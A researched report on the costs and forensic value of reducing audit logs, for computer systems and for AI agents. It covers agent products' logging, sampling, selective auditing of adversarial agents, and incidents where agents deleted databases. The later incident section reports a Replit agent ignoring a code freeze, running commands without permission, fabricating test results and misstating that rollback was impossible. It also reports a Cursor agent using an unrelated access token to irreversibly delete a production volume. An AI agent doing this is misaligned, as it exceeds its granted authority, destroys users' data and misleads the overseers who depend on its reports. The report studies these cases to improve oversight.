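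Researchers study discarding log entries because audit logs take up so much space. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier measurements of about 1 gigabyte a day for a workstation and 3 to 33 gigabytes for a web server. Organisations often delete such logs after a few days. If they keep them longer, a simple search for the cause of one event can take days. *LESS* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a bank whose 200,000 machines could produce 70 petabytes a year, which is also about 1 gigabyte per machine per day.

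### Tracing an attack through a graph

Analysts investigate an attack by turning the log into a provenance graph. In the form *ProGQL* (2025) describes, each node is a process (a running program), a file or a network connection. Each edge is a recorded event, with a start time, an end time and an arrow in the direction the data moved, so the arrow runs from a file to a process when the process reads the file, and from the process to the file when it writes.

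Backward tracing starts at a symptom and follows the arrows in reverse to whatever could have caused it. Forward tracing starts at a cause and follows the arrows to everything it could have affected. Analysts typically trace back from something suspicious to the attacker's point of entry, then forward from there to find the damage. *SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2017) combined the two with rules about which data were trustworthy or sensitive, and reduced 38.5 million events to an attack graph of 130.

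The table shows an invented attack on an office computer.

| | Event | Arrow | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The browser receives data from an unfamiliar website | Website → browser | Read |
| 2 | The browser saves a script | Browser → script | Write |
| 3 | A command shell reads the script | Script → shell | Read |
| 4 | The shell starts a helper program | Shell → helper | Start |
| 5 | The helper reads the customer file | Customer file → helper | Read |
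| 6 | The helper writes an archive | Helper → archive | Write |
| 7 | The backup program reads the archive | Archive → backup program | Read |
| 8 | The backup program sends data to an outside address | Backup program → address | Write |

If someone notices event 8, a backward trace from it leads through the backup program and the archive to the helper, where it splits. One branch ends at the customer file, which is probably what the attacker took. The other runs through the shell, the script and the browser to the website where the attack began. A forward trace from the website would then find anything else the attack had altered.

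Deleting the four reads, all of which were permitted, makes the backward trace from event 8 stop at the backup program. Four disconnected facts remain: the browser saved a script, the shell started a helper, the helper wrote an archive, and the backup program sent something out. An investigator might guess from the times that they belong together, but the customer file no longer appears in the log. An exception-only log would be empty, because nothing blocked or escalated any of the eight events.

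A full log can have the opposite problem of too many possible causes. If the backup program had read 3,000 files that morning before event 8, the log would show that it read them and then sent data, but not which bytes it sent, so an investigator would have to treat all 3,000 files as possible sources. Researchers call this dependency explosion. *Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks*, by Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues, attributes it to long-running processes, which accumulate dependencies that are hard to unravel.

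Software that tracks individual bytes through a program slows the program by a factor of two to ten or more, according to *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018). A technique with less overhead divides a long-running process into units of work, such as one pass through a loop, and links each output only to the inputs of its own unit. This generally requires modifying each application, which is difficult for a company that runs hundreds of them.

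### Rules for thinning a log

The safest entries to delete are repeats that don't change which files and processes depend on which others. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* proposed merging these repeats into a single entry. If a process writes to the same file twice and reads nothing in between, the second write adds no new possible source for the file's contents. So if the helper wrote its archive in 500 pieces without reading anything further, the log could keep one entry for all 500 writes.

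That rule fails when reads and writes alternate. A process may read file A and then write to file B, and repeat this a thousand times. Hossain and colleagues would keep only the first read and the first write, provided nothing had changed A in the meantime. Their method gives a process or file a new version when it takes in something new that could affect later events. An event is redundant if its target already depends on the current version of its source. They call this "full dependence" preservation. A variant, "source dependence", discards more events, keeping just enough to identify which original sources, such as network connections and pre-existing files, could have influenced each item.

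Both variants delete only entries for reads, writes and loads, which made up over 95% of events in most of the researchers' data. They keep every entry for starting a program or renaming or removing a file. If the backup program had read the archive 50 times, 49 of those entries could be deleted, but one would stay to connect the archive to the upload.

Another approach, used by a system called LogGC, is to remove entries about short-lived objects that have no lasting effect. If a process creates a temporary file and deletes it, and no other process touches it, LogGC drops every entry about that file. Entries about the archive in the example would stay in the log even if the helper later deleted the archive, because the backup program had read it. Treating network connections this way is riskier because they are all short-lived, and Michael and colleagues warn that LogGC could delete the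 entries that show data leaving the machine.

A third approach is to learn how a program normally behaves and keep full detail only when it does something else. Michael and colleagues built LogApprox, which does this for files. For each process, it groups files whose names are at least 70% similar and whose paths differ by no more than one folder. It replaces their names with a general pattern and merges repeated entries as if the whole group were one file. The entries for hundreds of a browser's routine data files can then be reduced to a few. LogApprox leaves entries about processes and network connections unchanged.

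Recent systems still use simple versions of these rules. *CLIProv* (2025) removes entries about temporary, log and cache files. *ProHunter* (2026) keeps only the first of a run of consecutive duplicates. For each remote connection, it also keeps only the first sending or receiving event in every five minutes. The remaining entries show that a connection was used but not how much, so an intruder who sent 200 batches of data over one connection within a single five-minute window could leave one entry. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues warn that merging reads and writes can also hide ransomware, which produces long runs of both as it encrypts files.

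### How much evidence survives

Before 2020, researchers usually defended a thinning method by showing that it still allowed them to solve a few chosen attacks. Michael and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on the question an investigator happened to ask, so they defined three scores. Each is the percentage of relevant events that remain after thinning, and they differ in which events count as relevant:

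- The *lossless* score counts every event. It suits an attacker who might pass information by hidden means, such as the timing of system calls, so that any entry could matter.
- The *causality-preserving* score counts only events that carry a new flow of information. If the full log has 200 of these and the thinned log has 150, the score is 75%.
- The *attack-preserving* score counts only the new flows that belong to the attack and don't also occur in normal operation.

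The team launched six known exploits, including attacks on the Firefox browser and the administration tool Webmin, in a controlled virtual machine. Two of the researchers marked every log entry on the forward trace from the point where the attacker got in. The team measured how much storage each method saved on separate logs from a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The table gives each method's savings on Theia, one of the computers in that exercise, and its scores across the six attacks.

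| Method | Share of Theia log removed | Causality-preserving score | Attack-preserving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging simple repeats | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing short-lived objects | 38% | At least 91% | 96% to 99% |
| LogApprox | 65% | At least 90% in four attacks, 36% at worst | 100% |
| Full dependence and source dependence | 85% and 91% | Up to 95%, but 6% to 17% in the two worst attacks | Up to 94%, but 7% to 17% in the two worst attacks |

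Two of the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The causality-preserving score is based on the rule for merging simple repeats, so that rule was bound to get 100%. Michael and colleagues designed both LogApprox and the score on which it does best. Their detailed example of the Webmin attack is reassuring, though. LogApprox cut the graph only from 13,026 events to 11,013, and an analyst could still reconstruct the whole attack. The main loss was the separate names of three library files that Webmin loads all the time.

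The low scores in the last row seem to contradict a proof by Hossain and colleagues that their two methods, full dependence and source dependence, preserve the results of the standard traces. They tested the methods on logs from two desktops and three servers. Full dependence cut the number of events by a factor of 7 on average and source dependence by 9.2, compared with 1.8 for merging simple repeats. The desktop logs contained five staged attacks. For each attack, backward and forward traces found the same number of processes, files and connections before and after thinning, and the team reports that they were the same ones.

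The two results are compatible because Michael and colleagues counted surviving events, while Hossain and colleagues checked the answers that traces gave. An investigator with the thinned log could still list every file the attacker might have reached, but would lose detail about how often something happened and would see a range of times for a merged entry instead of each exact time. Source dependence can also change the path that a trace finds, and its designers acknowledge that this may make an attack harder to interpret.

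Michael and colleagues point out that discarding most log entries may still be worthwhile for an organisation with little storage, because a sparse record can cover a longer period. If the log shrinks by a factor of 9.2, space for 30 days of events would hold about nine months of them. The longer coverage would have been worth the lost detail in the Microsoft mail intrusion, where a 30-day limit may have concealed the true start date.

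These savings may not carry over fully to other machines. Michael and colleagues rebuilt the competing methods from published descriptions, without the original code, so their versions may differ from the originals. Hossain and colleagues processed 860,000 events a second on a laptop using dependence preservation, but Cheng and colleagues report that a later test of eight methods found it slow to compute and suited only to certain workloads.

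A system can even stop logging reads altogether if another entry preserves the links they provided. Hossain and colleagues describe ProTracer, which keeps a running list of what each process has read and attaches it to the process's next write. In the office example, the entry for event 6 would record that the helper had read the customer file. But the lists grow, and a process that read 1,000 files and made 100 writes could need up to 100,000 references, compared with 1,100 ordinary entries. ProTracer avoids this by dividing processes into small units of work. When Hossain and colleagues tried the method without that division, the log became more than ten times larger.

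### Keeping only departures from normal

Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues (2022), in *Ellipsis*, tested the idea of learned normal behaviour on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. An autopilot is an unusually good subject because it does the same few things over and over. In 95% of the passes through its main loop, ArduPilot made the same sequence of 14 system calls. Ellipsis takes advantage of this in four steps:

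1. Before deployment, it runs the program and saves the common sequences as templates, with their arguments and usual timing.
2. During operation, it holds each new sequence in temporary memory and compares it with the templates.
3. If the whole sequence matches, it logs a single entry naming the template.
4. If a call is out of place, the sequence is incomplete or the timing is wrong, it logs every call in full.

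Over a run of about 250 seconds, Ellipsis produced a log 80% smaller than the one from Linux's standard audit system. A version that also combined consecutive matches produced one 93% smaller. Thinning also made the record more complete, because the standard system's memory buffer filled up and lost entries whenever the loop ran faster than 100 times a second. Ellipsis lost none at any speed tested, up to 400 times a second.

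The researchers then had a malicious program override the drone's throttle signals. Ellipsis summarised the autopilot's normal activity and recorded in full the attacker's calls to open, write to and close the control files. It did not record the attacker's preparation, repeatedly checking the clock to learn when the autopilot updated its signals. The researchers had not set clock checks to be audited, so an unthinned log would also have missed them.

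Unlike an exception-only log, Ellipsis keeps an entry for normal behaviour. An investigator can expand the entry with the template to recover the calls in order, with their relevant arguments, but not their exact times or how different tasks' calls interleaved. In an exception-only log, a gap could mean that the autopilot flew normally, that it stopped, or that the logger failed.

Office computers and company servers are far less predictable than an autopilot. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined logs from customers of two commercial security services with about 15,000 users between them. In the DARPA test data that most researchers rely on, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar activity. On a real machine the share was about 65%, and around a fifth of processes did only things the software had not seen before, though all of this activity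 was harmless.

Xiao and colleagues tested attack detectors, but their findings are also a problem for methods that shrink logs. A log of unusual activity would fill with unfamiliar but harmless events, which takes up storage but loses no evidence. The more serious problem is that some attackers had broken in before monitoring began. Software that learned what is normal from such a machine would treat parts of the attack as normal and discard some of the evidence.

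Log size still limits this kind of analysis, according to *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026). One alternative is to compress the log without deleting anything. On DARPA's data, *LESS* needed less than a fifth of the disk space of the best earlier method and searched the compressed log faster. Compression avoids having to predict which entries an investigator will need, but it doesn't improve privacy or reduce the number of possible causes a trace turns up.

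The proofs for dependence preservation also cover only deletions made by the researchers' own rules, not entries that an intruder deletes or a full buffer drops. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, checked 38 papers on provenance-based detectors and found none that specified which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. In 28 of the papers, the researchers trusted the recorded evidence or left tampering out of scope.

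### Why selecting by outcome breaks the trace

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the software could delete about six events in seven because it checked which links each deletion would break. That check does not depend on whether a rule blocked or allowed the action. A blocked read moves no data, so it adds no arrow to the graph, while a permitted read may be the only link between the customer file and the program that stole it. An exception-only log keeps blocked attempts and discards permitted actions, so it loses the events that connect causes to effects. None of these studies offers a proof or a favourable test for selecting events in this way.

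Suppose a firewall had blocked the helper from sending the archive out directly, before the backup program read it. An exception-only log would contain two good leads, the helper's name and the outside address. But it would have no arrows to the helper from the shell or the customer file, and none from the helper to the archive, so neither trace could start. If event 8 had needed a person's approval, the log would contain the upload as an escalation but still wouldn't show what the backup program had sent. Even deleting one event in ten at random would leave all eight in place 43% of the time.

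### From system calls to tool calls

These studies all concern system calls, and their results apply only partly to the tool calls of AI agents. The basic graph does carry over. If an agent reads a client's file and then emails a consultant, one arrow runs from the file to the agent and another from the agent to the consultant. Deleting the entry for the permitted read leaves the email with no recorded source. When an agent runs commands on a computer, the operating system can log the system calls they make, and the same methods apply directly. When an agent calls an outside service, the computer's own log may show little more than a network connection.

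Merging repeated log entries is riskier for AI agents than for operating systems. An operating system can detect whether a local file has changed between two reads, but two identical web searches ten minutes apart may return different pages, and the agent's operator has no record of what changed outside the agent's system. A safe rule for merging entries would have to compare the results as well as the calls.

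Removing short-lived files is also harder to justify. A plan that an agent writes to a temporary file and then deletes may affect no other program, but it could be the best surviving evidence of what the agent was trying to do. Learned templates would probably save little, because an agent that handles a refund in the morning and a software fault in the afternoon doesn't repeat a fixed sequence like the autopilot's 14-call loop.

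Dependency explosion could be severe, since anything a language model has read during a run may influence what it does next. Each run provides a boundary, like the units of work in the system-call studies, but a run that lasts for days brings the problem back. Tool calls have one advantage over system-call logs, which omit the data itself, because their arguments and results are often readable text. If an agent's email contains a client's phone number, an investigator with the full tool results can search for the number and find which file it came from.

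Deleting whole entries would also save less space in an agent's log than in a system-call log. A single tool call to read a document may cause dozens of system calls, so an agent's log should have far fewer entries for the same work. Much of its bulk is probably the documents, web pages and messages inside those entries. If the log kept every call but shortened or removed the content of the less important ones, an investigator could still trace which sources an agent had used before it acted.

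## AI agent products: what goes to the audit log and what to telemetry

Many AI agent products can already keep an entry for every tool call while leaving out most of its content. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and three smaller developers each describe records of permitted calls as well as refusals, so none of their products is designed to log only exceptions. Three of the products export or write nothing until someone turns logging on, so a customer can still end up with no log. Several send audit records through the same channels as operational telemetry, where filters and sampling can remove routine entries and leave only the exceptions.

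### Where six products put their records

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in cloud systems. Redpanda and Solace sell platforms for running a company's agents, and JD.AI is a small open-source agent. The details for Codex come from OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, those for Redpanda from its *Review the Audit Log* (2026), and those for JD.AI from its *Audit logging* guide.

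| Product | Where records go, and for how long | Permitted tool calls | Blocked calls and approvals | Prompts and results | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The customer's log store, for as long as the customer chooses | Decision and outcome, without arguments | Decision, and whether a setting or a person made it | Only their size | No |
| Codex | The customer's log store, for as long as the customer chooses | Decision, outcome and a snippet of output | Decision, and whether a setting or a person made it | Output snippets, but not prompts | No |
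| Azure SRE Agent | A monitoring service, for as long as the customer's settings specify | Every call, with input and output | People's approvals and rejections | Tool results and the agent's replies | Yes |
| Redpanda | A dedicated audit log, with no period stated | Every call, with the policy that allowed it | Denials, with the policy behind them | Up to 16 KiB of each request and response, sometimes redacted | Depends on the deployment |
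| Solace | The software's ordinary log output, for as long as the customer chooses | User, tool and duration | Denials, with the permission required | Neither | Yes |
| JD.AI | A daily file, until someone deletes it | Tool, arguments and status | Refusals by a rule or a user | Neither | No |

Vendors use the name "audit log" for different kinds of records. Microsoft uses it for the Azure SRE Agent's records, although they go to Application Insights, a software-monitoring service. Celigo, which sells software for connecting business systems, uses it for a record of who created or changed an agent. Tool calls go into separate execution logs, which Celigo keeps for 30 days by default. A company that preserved only Celigo's audit log could find out who gave an agent access to email, but not whom the agent emailed.

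Anthropic calls Claude Code's exported events the source of audit data, but customers have to set up the export and storage themselves. By default, the events would show that the agent ran a shell command but not which command. An administrator can add arguments, prompts and results through separate settings. Even then, Claude Code shortens long content and leaves out the model's extended reasoning, so the export may not show why the agent acted.

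Claude Code records approvals in detail, but the record is easy to misread. If a developer working interactively approves file edits for the rest of a session, the entry for that choice lists the user as the source. Entries for later edits under the same approval list configuration as the source and don't show which rule or approval applied. To learn who authorised one of those edits, an investigator would have to find the earlier choice. An exception-only log would keep that choice, because it was an escalation, but omit the edits that followed.

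OpenAI's *Governance* describes a service that also lets enterprise customers retrieve Codex prompts, responses and identifying details for up to 30 days. The service covers use by people who sign in through ChatGPT, but not runs that use an API key, a credential that lets programs call the model directly. OpenAI tells customers who want a longer record to download the logs continuously. Without those downloads, a customer investigating a six-week incident like the Microsoft mail intrusion would probably have lost the earliest records.

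Default settings can also leave out denied requests. As is usual for cloud services, AWS's gateway for agents logs changes to the service by default but not its use. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* lists access-denied errors among the records that customers must switch on.

### How a filter creates an exception-only log

JD.AI labels a successful tool call "Debug", the lowest of five severity levels, and a call that a policy denies "Warning". For busy deployments, *Audit logging* suggests filtering for "Warning" and above. This would cut storage costs and retain all policy denials, but the log could lose nearly all permitted calls.

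That filter would also remove some refusals. When a user declines a tool call, JD.AI labels the entry "Info", which is below "Warning". If an employee had declined the export in the earlier office example, the filtered log would contain neither the attempt nor the email that followed.

Solace also assigns successful tool runs a severity below "Warning", and its audit records share a severity threshold with the software's other logs. An administrator who raised that threshold to reduce log volume could therefore accidentally keep successful tool runs out of the audit log.

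Redpanda's platform selects events differently. It logs every agent call to a tool or language model, allowed or denied, but logs session setup and keep-alive messages only if they fail or a policy refuses them. This is sensible for keep-alive messages, which reveal little about what an agent did. The same rule is riskier for requests to list the available tools, because the model reads the tool descriptions in the replies. If someone hid a malicious instruction in a description, the audit log would show the agent's later calls but not the text that caused them. Redpanda directs investigators to separate transcripts for the details of an agent's conversation, and they might find the instruction there.

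### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Claude Code and Codex export their records through OpenTelemetry, in which a *span* records one timed operation, such as a call to a language model. A *trace* is a set of linked spans from the same request. For an office agent, one span might cover the whole task and contain a smaller span for each model call, file read and email.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these spans standard names and fields so that different monitoring products can read them. A tool call can have three main fields:

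- `gen_ai.tool.call.id` identifies the call.
- `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` contains what the agent sent to the tool.
- `gen_ai.tool.call.result` contains what came back, if the call succeeded.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes it optional ("Opt-In") to record the model's input and output messages, which can include tool arguments and results. A developer can therefore follow the conventions and still produce a trace that shows an email tool ran but not the recipient or the message.

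The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that an earlier version recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many events that were hard to search. Newer versions put the content on the span or in a single event. TrueFoundry, which sells tools for running AI systems, notes that the conventions still have "Development" status. Claude Code does not use the conventions' standard fields for token counts, so an investigator comparing two products may have to match one product's fields to the other's.

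### What sampling does to a ten-call episode

OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default, according to *OpenTelemetry Sampling* by the monitoring company Uptrace. Uptrace recommends that most applications keep a fixed percentage instead, and gives 10% as an example.

In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace at the start, before the request's outcome is known. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends a version in which every later span follows the decision for the first one, so the software keeps or drops the whole trace.

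Suppose an agent causes harm through ten tool calls, and the software keeps 10% of traces. If all ten calls are in one trace, there is a 10% chance that the software keeps them all. If they are in ten traces that the software samples independently, the chance is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. In general, the chance is the sampling rate raised to the power of the number of traces.

| Share of traces kept | Chance that one trace with all ten calls survives | Chance that ten separate traces all survive |
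|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

When a customer turns on Claude Code's tracing, each user prompt normally starts a new trace, so a conversation with ten prompts produces ten traces. If each trace were sampled independently at 10%, an investigator would have one of the ten on average, and none 35% of the time. Sampling whole sessions would keep the calls together, but a 10% rate would still discard nine sessions in ten.

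Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after the trace is complete, so it can take errors into account. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, suggests keeping up to 100% of traces with errors. The email to the consultant was sent without an error, so such a rule would treat it as routine.

A rule based on errors could also miss blocked calls. Claude Code marks a span as an error if a tool fails while running, but it never marks the span for the permission wait that way. If a user refused a call and nothing else went wrong, the trace would probably contain no error. To keep refusals, an engineer would have to write a rule specifically for them.

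### Reasons to leave routine calls out of the audit log

Volume and cost are the most obvious reasons. In its instructions for logging gateway calls, AWS warns that a busy gateway can quickly generate thousands of entries, for which customers pay extra.

An agent that had to wait for confirmation of each log entry would act more slowly, and might stop altogether if the log store failed. JD.AI avoids this by ignoring logging errors and letting the agent carry on, so entries can go missing, including those for refusals.

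Companies also leave prompts and tool results out of audit logs because these can contain secrets and personal data, and data-protection law may limit how long a company can keep personal data. Solace leaves tool arguments, prompts and responses out of its audit records for this reason. Celigo lets customers collect them, but only after an owner or administrator consents to storing them, and it records that decision in its audit log.

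Reviewers' time is limited too. If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and a person can check one every ten seconds, checking one day's calls would take that person about 278 hours. Whether the unread entries are worth keeping depends largely on how much it costs to keep them.

### A storage estimate

Elastic, a search-software company, recorded what Cursor, a coding agent, did on its employees' computers. Its *13 million tool calls* reports more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines in two months. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, so an audit log that omitted permitted reads would miss much of what the agents did.

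At that rate, the company would generate about 78 million events a year. The estimate below uses the following assumptions:

- An entry takes up 2 kilobytes without content, or 60 kilobytes with it. Claude Code's default limit for most long content is 60 kilobytes, and many calls would need much less.
- The log service charges $0.50 for each gigabyte it takes in.
- Storage costs 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, and the company always holds a full year of entries.
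- The company keeps one uncompressed copy. The estimate leaves out staff time and fast search.

| | Without content | With content |
|---|---|---|
| Data per year | 156 GB | 4,680 GB |
| Intake | $78 | $2,340 |
| Storage for a year | $47 | $1,404 |
| Total per year | $125 | $3,744 |
| Per machine | $0.11 | $3.40 |

Even if the true cost were ten times higher, keeping every tool call with its content would cost $34 per machine each year. If one event in 100 were a refusal or an escalation, an exception-only log would save the company about $3,700 a year in total, which is a small saving for losing 99% of the events. The full record would also take up about 4 gigabytes per machine per year, far less than a log of system calls, which would take up about 1 gigabyte per day.

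The cost could become significant if there were far more events than planned, as happened with the US stock market's audit trail. A hundredfold increase in events would raise the cost to about $374,000 a year.

Careless design can also increase the storage needed. Each request to a language model usually contains the whole conversation so far. If a run makes 100 model calls and each adds 5 kilobytes to the conversation, storing every piece once takes 500 kilobytes. Storing all 100 requests in full takes about 25 megabytes, or 50 times as much, and adds almost no evidence.

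### Recording every action but reviewing only some

The main reply to these objections is that logs should record every action an agent takes, and people or models should review only a selection, which is how auditors treat ledgers. The privacy risk remains, as it does with ledgers.

Elastic's deployment comes close to this approach. Its logging script could block actions, but it approves and records them all. To avoid slowing the agent, the script approves each action before writing the entry. Elastic restricts access to the records and leaves out prompts, file contents and the model's responses. Before the rollout, it told employees what it would collect, and it reports no objection to the basic idea. The company acknowledges that without prompts or reasoning, its records cannot show intent.

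OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team uses a fuller record. When security software on a computer raises an alert about Codex, an AI system examines the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any network blocks, then gives its analysis to staff. The alert determines which run they examine, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary entries recorded before it.

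*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested selective review. Its system stores every event in a log that agents can add to but cannot read or change. Before each action, a set of rules that take little compute determines whether a language model should audit it. Some rules check only the pending action, while others also check the log for earlier events, such as the agent reading sensitive data before trying to send something out. A rule of the second kind could catch the email to the consultant, but only if the log contained the permitted read of the customer file.

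The auditing model receives the task and the agent's recent records, then rates the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags a run after one malicious rating or three suspicious ones. Another language model improves the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. The system accepts a change only if it raises this score:

score = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ original token cost)

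Tokens are the units of text a model processes. Token use counts for little in the score, since halving it from its original level is worth only as much as detecting another 5% of harmful runs. On the runs used for tuning, the score rose from 0.325 to 0.829.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 149 recorded runs of agents doing simulated office work, 81 of them harmful.

| | Model audits every action | Gate before tuning | Gate after tuning |
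|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 66 of 81 (81.5%) | 30 of 81 (37.0%) | 59 of 81 (72.8%) |
| Harmless runs flagged | 8 of 68 (11.8%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved false alarms, but it detected seven fewer harmful runs. In two simulated multi-agent systems, it caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms and cut token use by more than 80%. Those tests included only 20 harmless runs in total, and Zhang and colleagues say future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations.

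The detection figures are probably too high. The auditing model's provider refused to process some runs, apparently because of harmful content, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Fourteen of the tuned gate's 59 detections were refusals of this kind. Without them, its detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for auditing every action. The false-positive rate also varied, reaching 24.2% on a separate set of runs.

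Even at the lower false-positive rate, false alarms could overwhelm reviewers. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a company with 100,000 runs would have 100 harmful ones. At the reported rates, the system would flag about 73 of those along with about 5,900 harmless runs, so only about one in 80 flagged runs would be harmful.

Zhang and colleagues examined ten harmful runs that the full audit caught and the gated system missed. In five, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently. In the other five, the gate skipped the action that had led the full audit to flag the run. The skipped actions included a software upgrade, a final report and two browser clicks. The log identified each click by a number rather than by the text on the button, so the gate could not identify what the agent had clicked.

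An exception-only log built from this gate would have omitted those five actions because the gate never escalated them. The full log keeps them for anyone who later learns of the harm, although an investigator might also struggle to work out what the two clicks did.

The study's figures also suggest that reviewing actions costs far more than storing them. A full audit used about 5,900 tokens per action, so auditing all 78 million events from the storage estimate would take about 460 billion tokens, or $460,000 at an assumed $1 per million. That overstates the cost somewhat, because one action can produce several of Elastic's events. If the gate saved 69% of the tokens, as it did in the test, the company would save about $317,000 a year on review. Discarding the permitted calls as well would save only about $3,700 more.

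## A deleted database: what an exception-only log can prove

Deleted data should be one of the easier harms to reconstruct, because the owner of a missing database soon notices and usually knows roughly when it disappeared. Since 2025, coding agents, which write software and run commands for their users, have caused several such losses. In most of these cases, no rule blocked the command that deleted the data.

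### Replit: an instruction, not a barrier

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI. The agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's social media posts, reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time.

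According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had told the agent to pause all changes and to show him any proposed change before making it. The agent evidently still had the technical access to make changes without his approval. Nothing seems to have blocked its commands or sent them to Lemkin for a decision, so an exception-only log would probably not have recorded the deletion.

Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's conversation with the agent. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statements that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". These support Lemkin's account, but they are weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because it wrote them when Lemkin questioned it afterwards and some of its other statements were false. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results and a false claim that rollback was impossible. The Stack notes that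 Replit's own documentation described a rollback that reversed database changes. Lemkin tried it and got the data back, according to the engineer Jack Vanlightly.

### PocketOS: one request in nine seconds

In the best-documented case of 2026, the AI agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Both PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

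PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the production database.

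Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms that the agent made the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid and gave access to the whole account, so Railway treated the request like any other from an engineer or an automated script. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used carried them out at once. An exception-only log at Railway would not have recorded the deletion, because the request was properly authorised and Railway accepted it.

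| Question | What the two accounts establish | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | One request deleted the volume holding the production database | The text of the request, which both companies published |
| In what order? | The agent met a login problem, searched for a token, then sent the request | Crane's account of the agent's session |
| Under whose authority? | The agent used a token with access to the whole account, and nobody approved the deletion | Both accounts |
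| With what effect? | PocketOS lost its data for about three days | Crane's posts and Railway's recovery |
| Why? | The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's own explanation, written afterwards |

The last answer is plausible but has the same weakness as the Replit agent's account. A transcript from before the deletion would be better evidence, because it could show whether the agent had checked what the volume contained. Users sometimes publish such transcripts. After Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, lost a user's files in July 2025, what is said to be the full session record went online, according to the AI Incident Database.

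Crane says every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that customers could restrict a token to one workspace or project, but that Railway's process made the broadest option the easiest to choose. A log entry showing the options PocketOS saw when it created its token, and the one it picked, would help settle this. Creating a token is a permitted operation, so an exception-only log would omit that entry too.

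The effect was also hard for the customer to judge. Crane believed the newest recoverable backup was three months old, and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. But Railway kept separate disaster backups. Abdelwahab explains that the old interface had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

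### Measuring what a log leaves out

In *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), Nian and colleagues offer a way to measure such gaps. They argue that a sound verdict on an agent's action requires a record of the action, its context, enough information to check it against the rules, the chain of responsibility, and protection against tampering. If any of these five is lacking, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

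They score the record of actions with two fractions:

- Action coverage is the number of relevant actions with at least one recorded detail, divided by the number of all relevant actions.
- Record fidelity is the average share of the needed details that survive, calculated only over the actions that appear in the log.

Fidelity doesn't count missing actions, so an exception-only log can score 100% while omitting nearly everything the agent did. A company that reported only fidelity could make a very sparse log look excellent.

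Lifecycle coverage measures how much of a run's context is visible, as the share of its stretches that the log reveals. A stretch is a series of consecutive actions in the same phase, such as planning, retrying or seeking approval. Gap burden is the total length of the missing stretches. Losing a single approval and losing a retry loop of 1,000 steps can reduce lifecycle coverage equally, but the gap burden is 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

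When an auditor checks a rule against a log, the result can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if any detail it requires is missing from the entries for every step that could have supplied that detail.

A rule might require an agent to back up a database within the hour before deleting it. Checking that rule requires the times of both the backup and the deletion. If the log omits successful backups, the backup time is missing, and no other entries can make up for it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from their definitions. It is still useful before an incident, because a company can list the details each rule needs and find out which rules its log could never check.

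The proposition doesn't work in reverse. A log might record who approved one deletion but not who approved another. It would then contain the necessary kind of detail, but the rule would still be undecidable for the second deletion. The framework also covers only rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes a rule like "Never delete anything important."

### The paper's experiments

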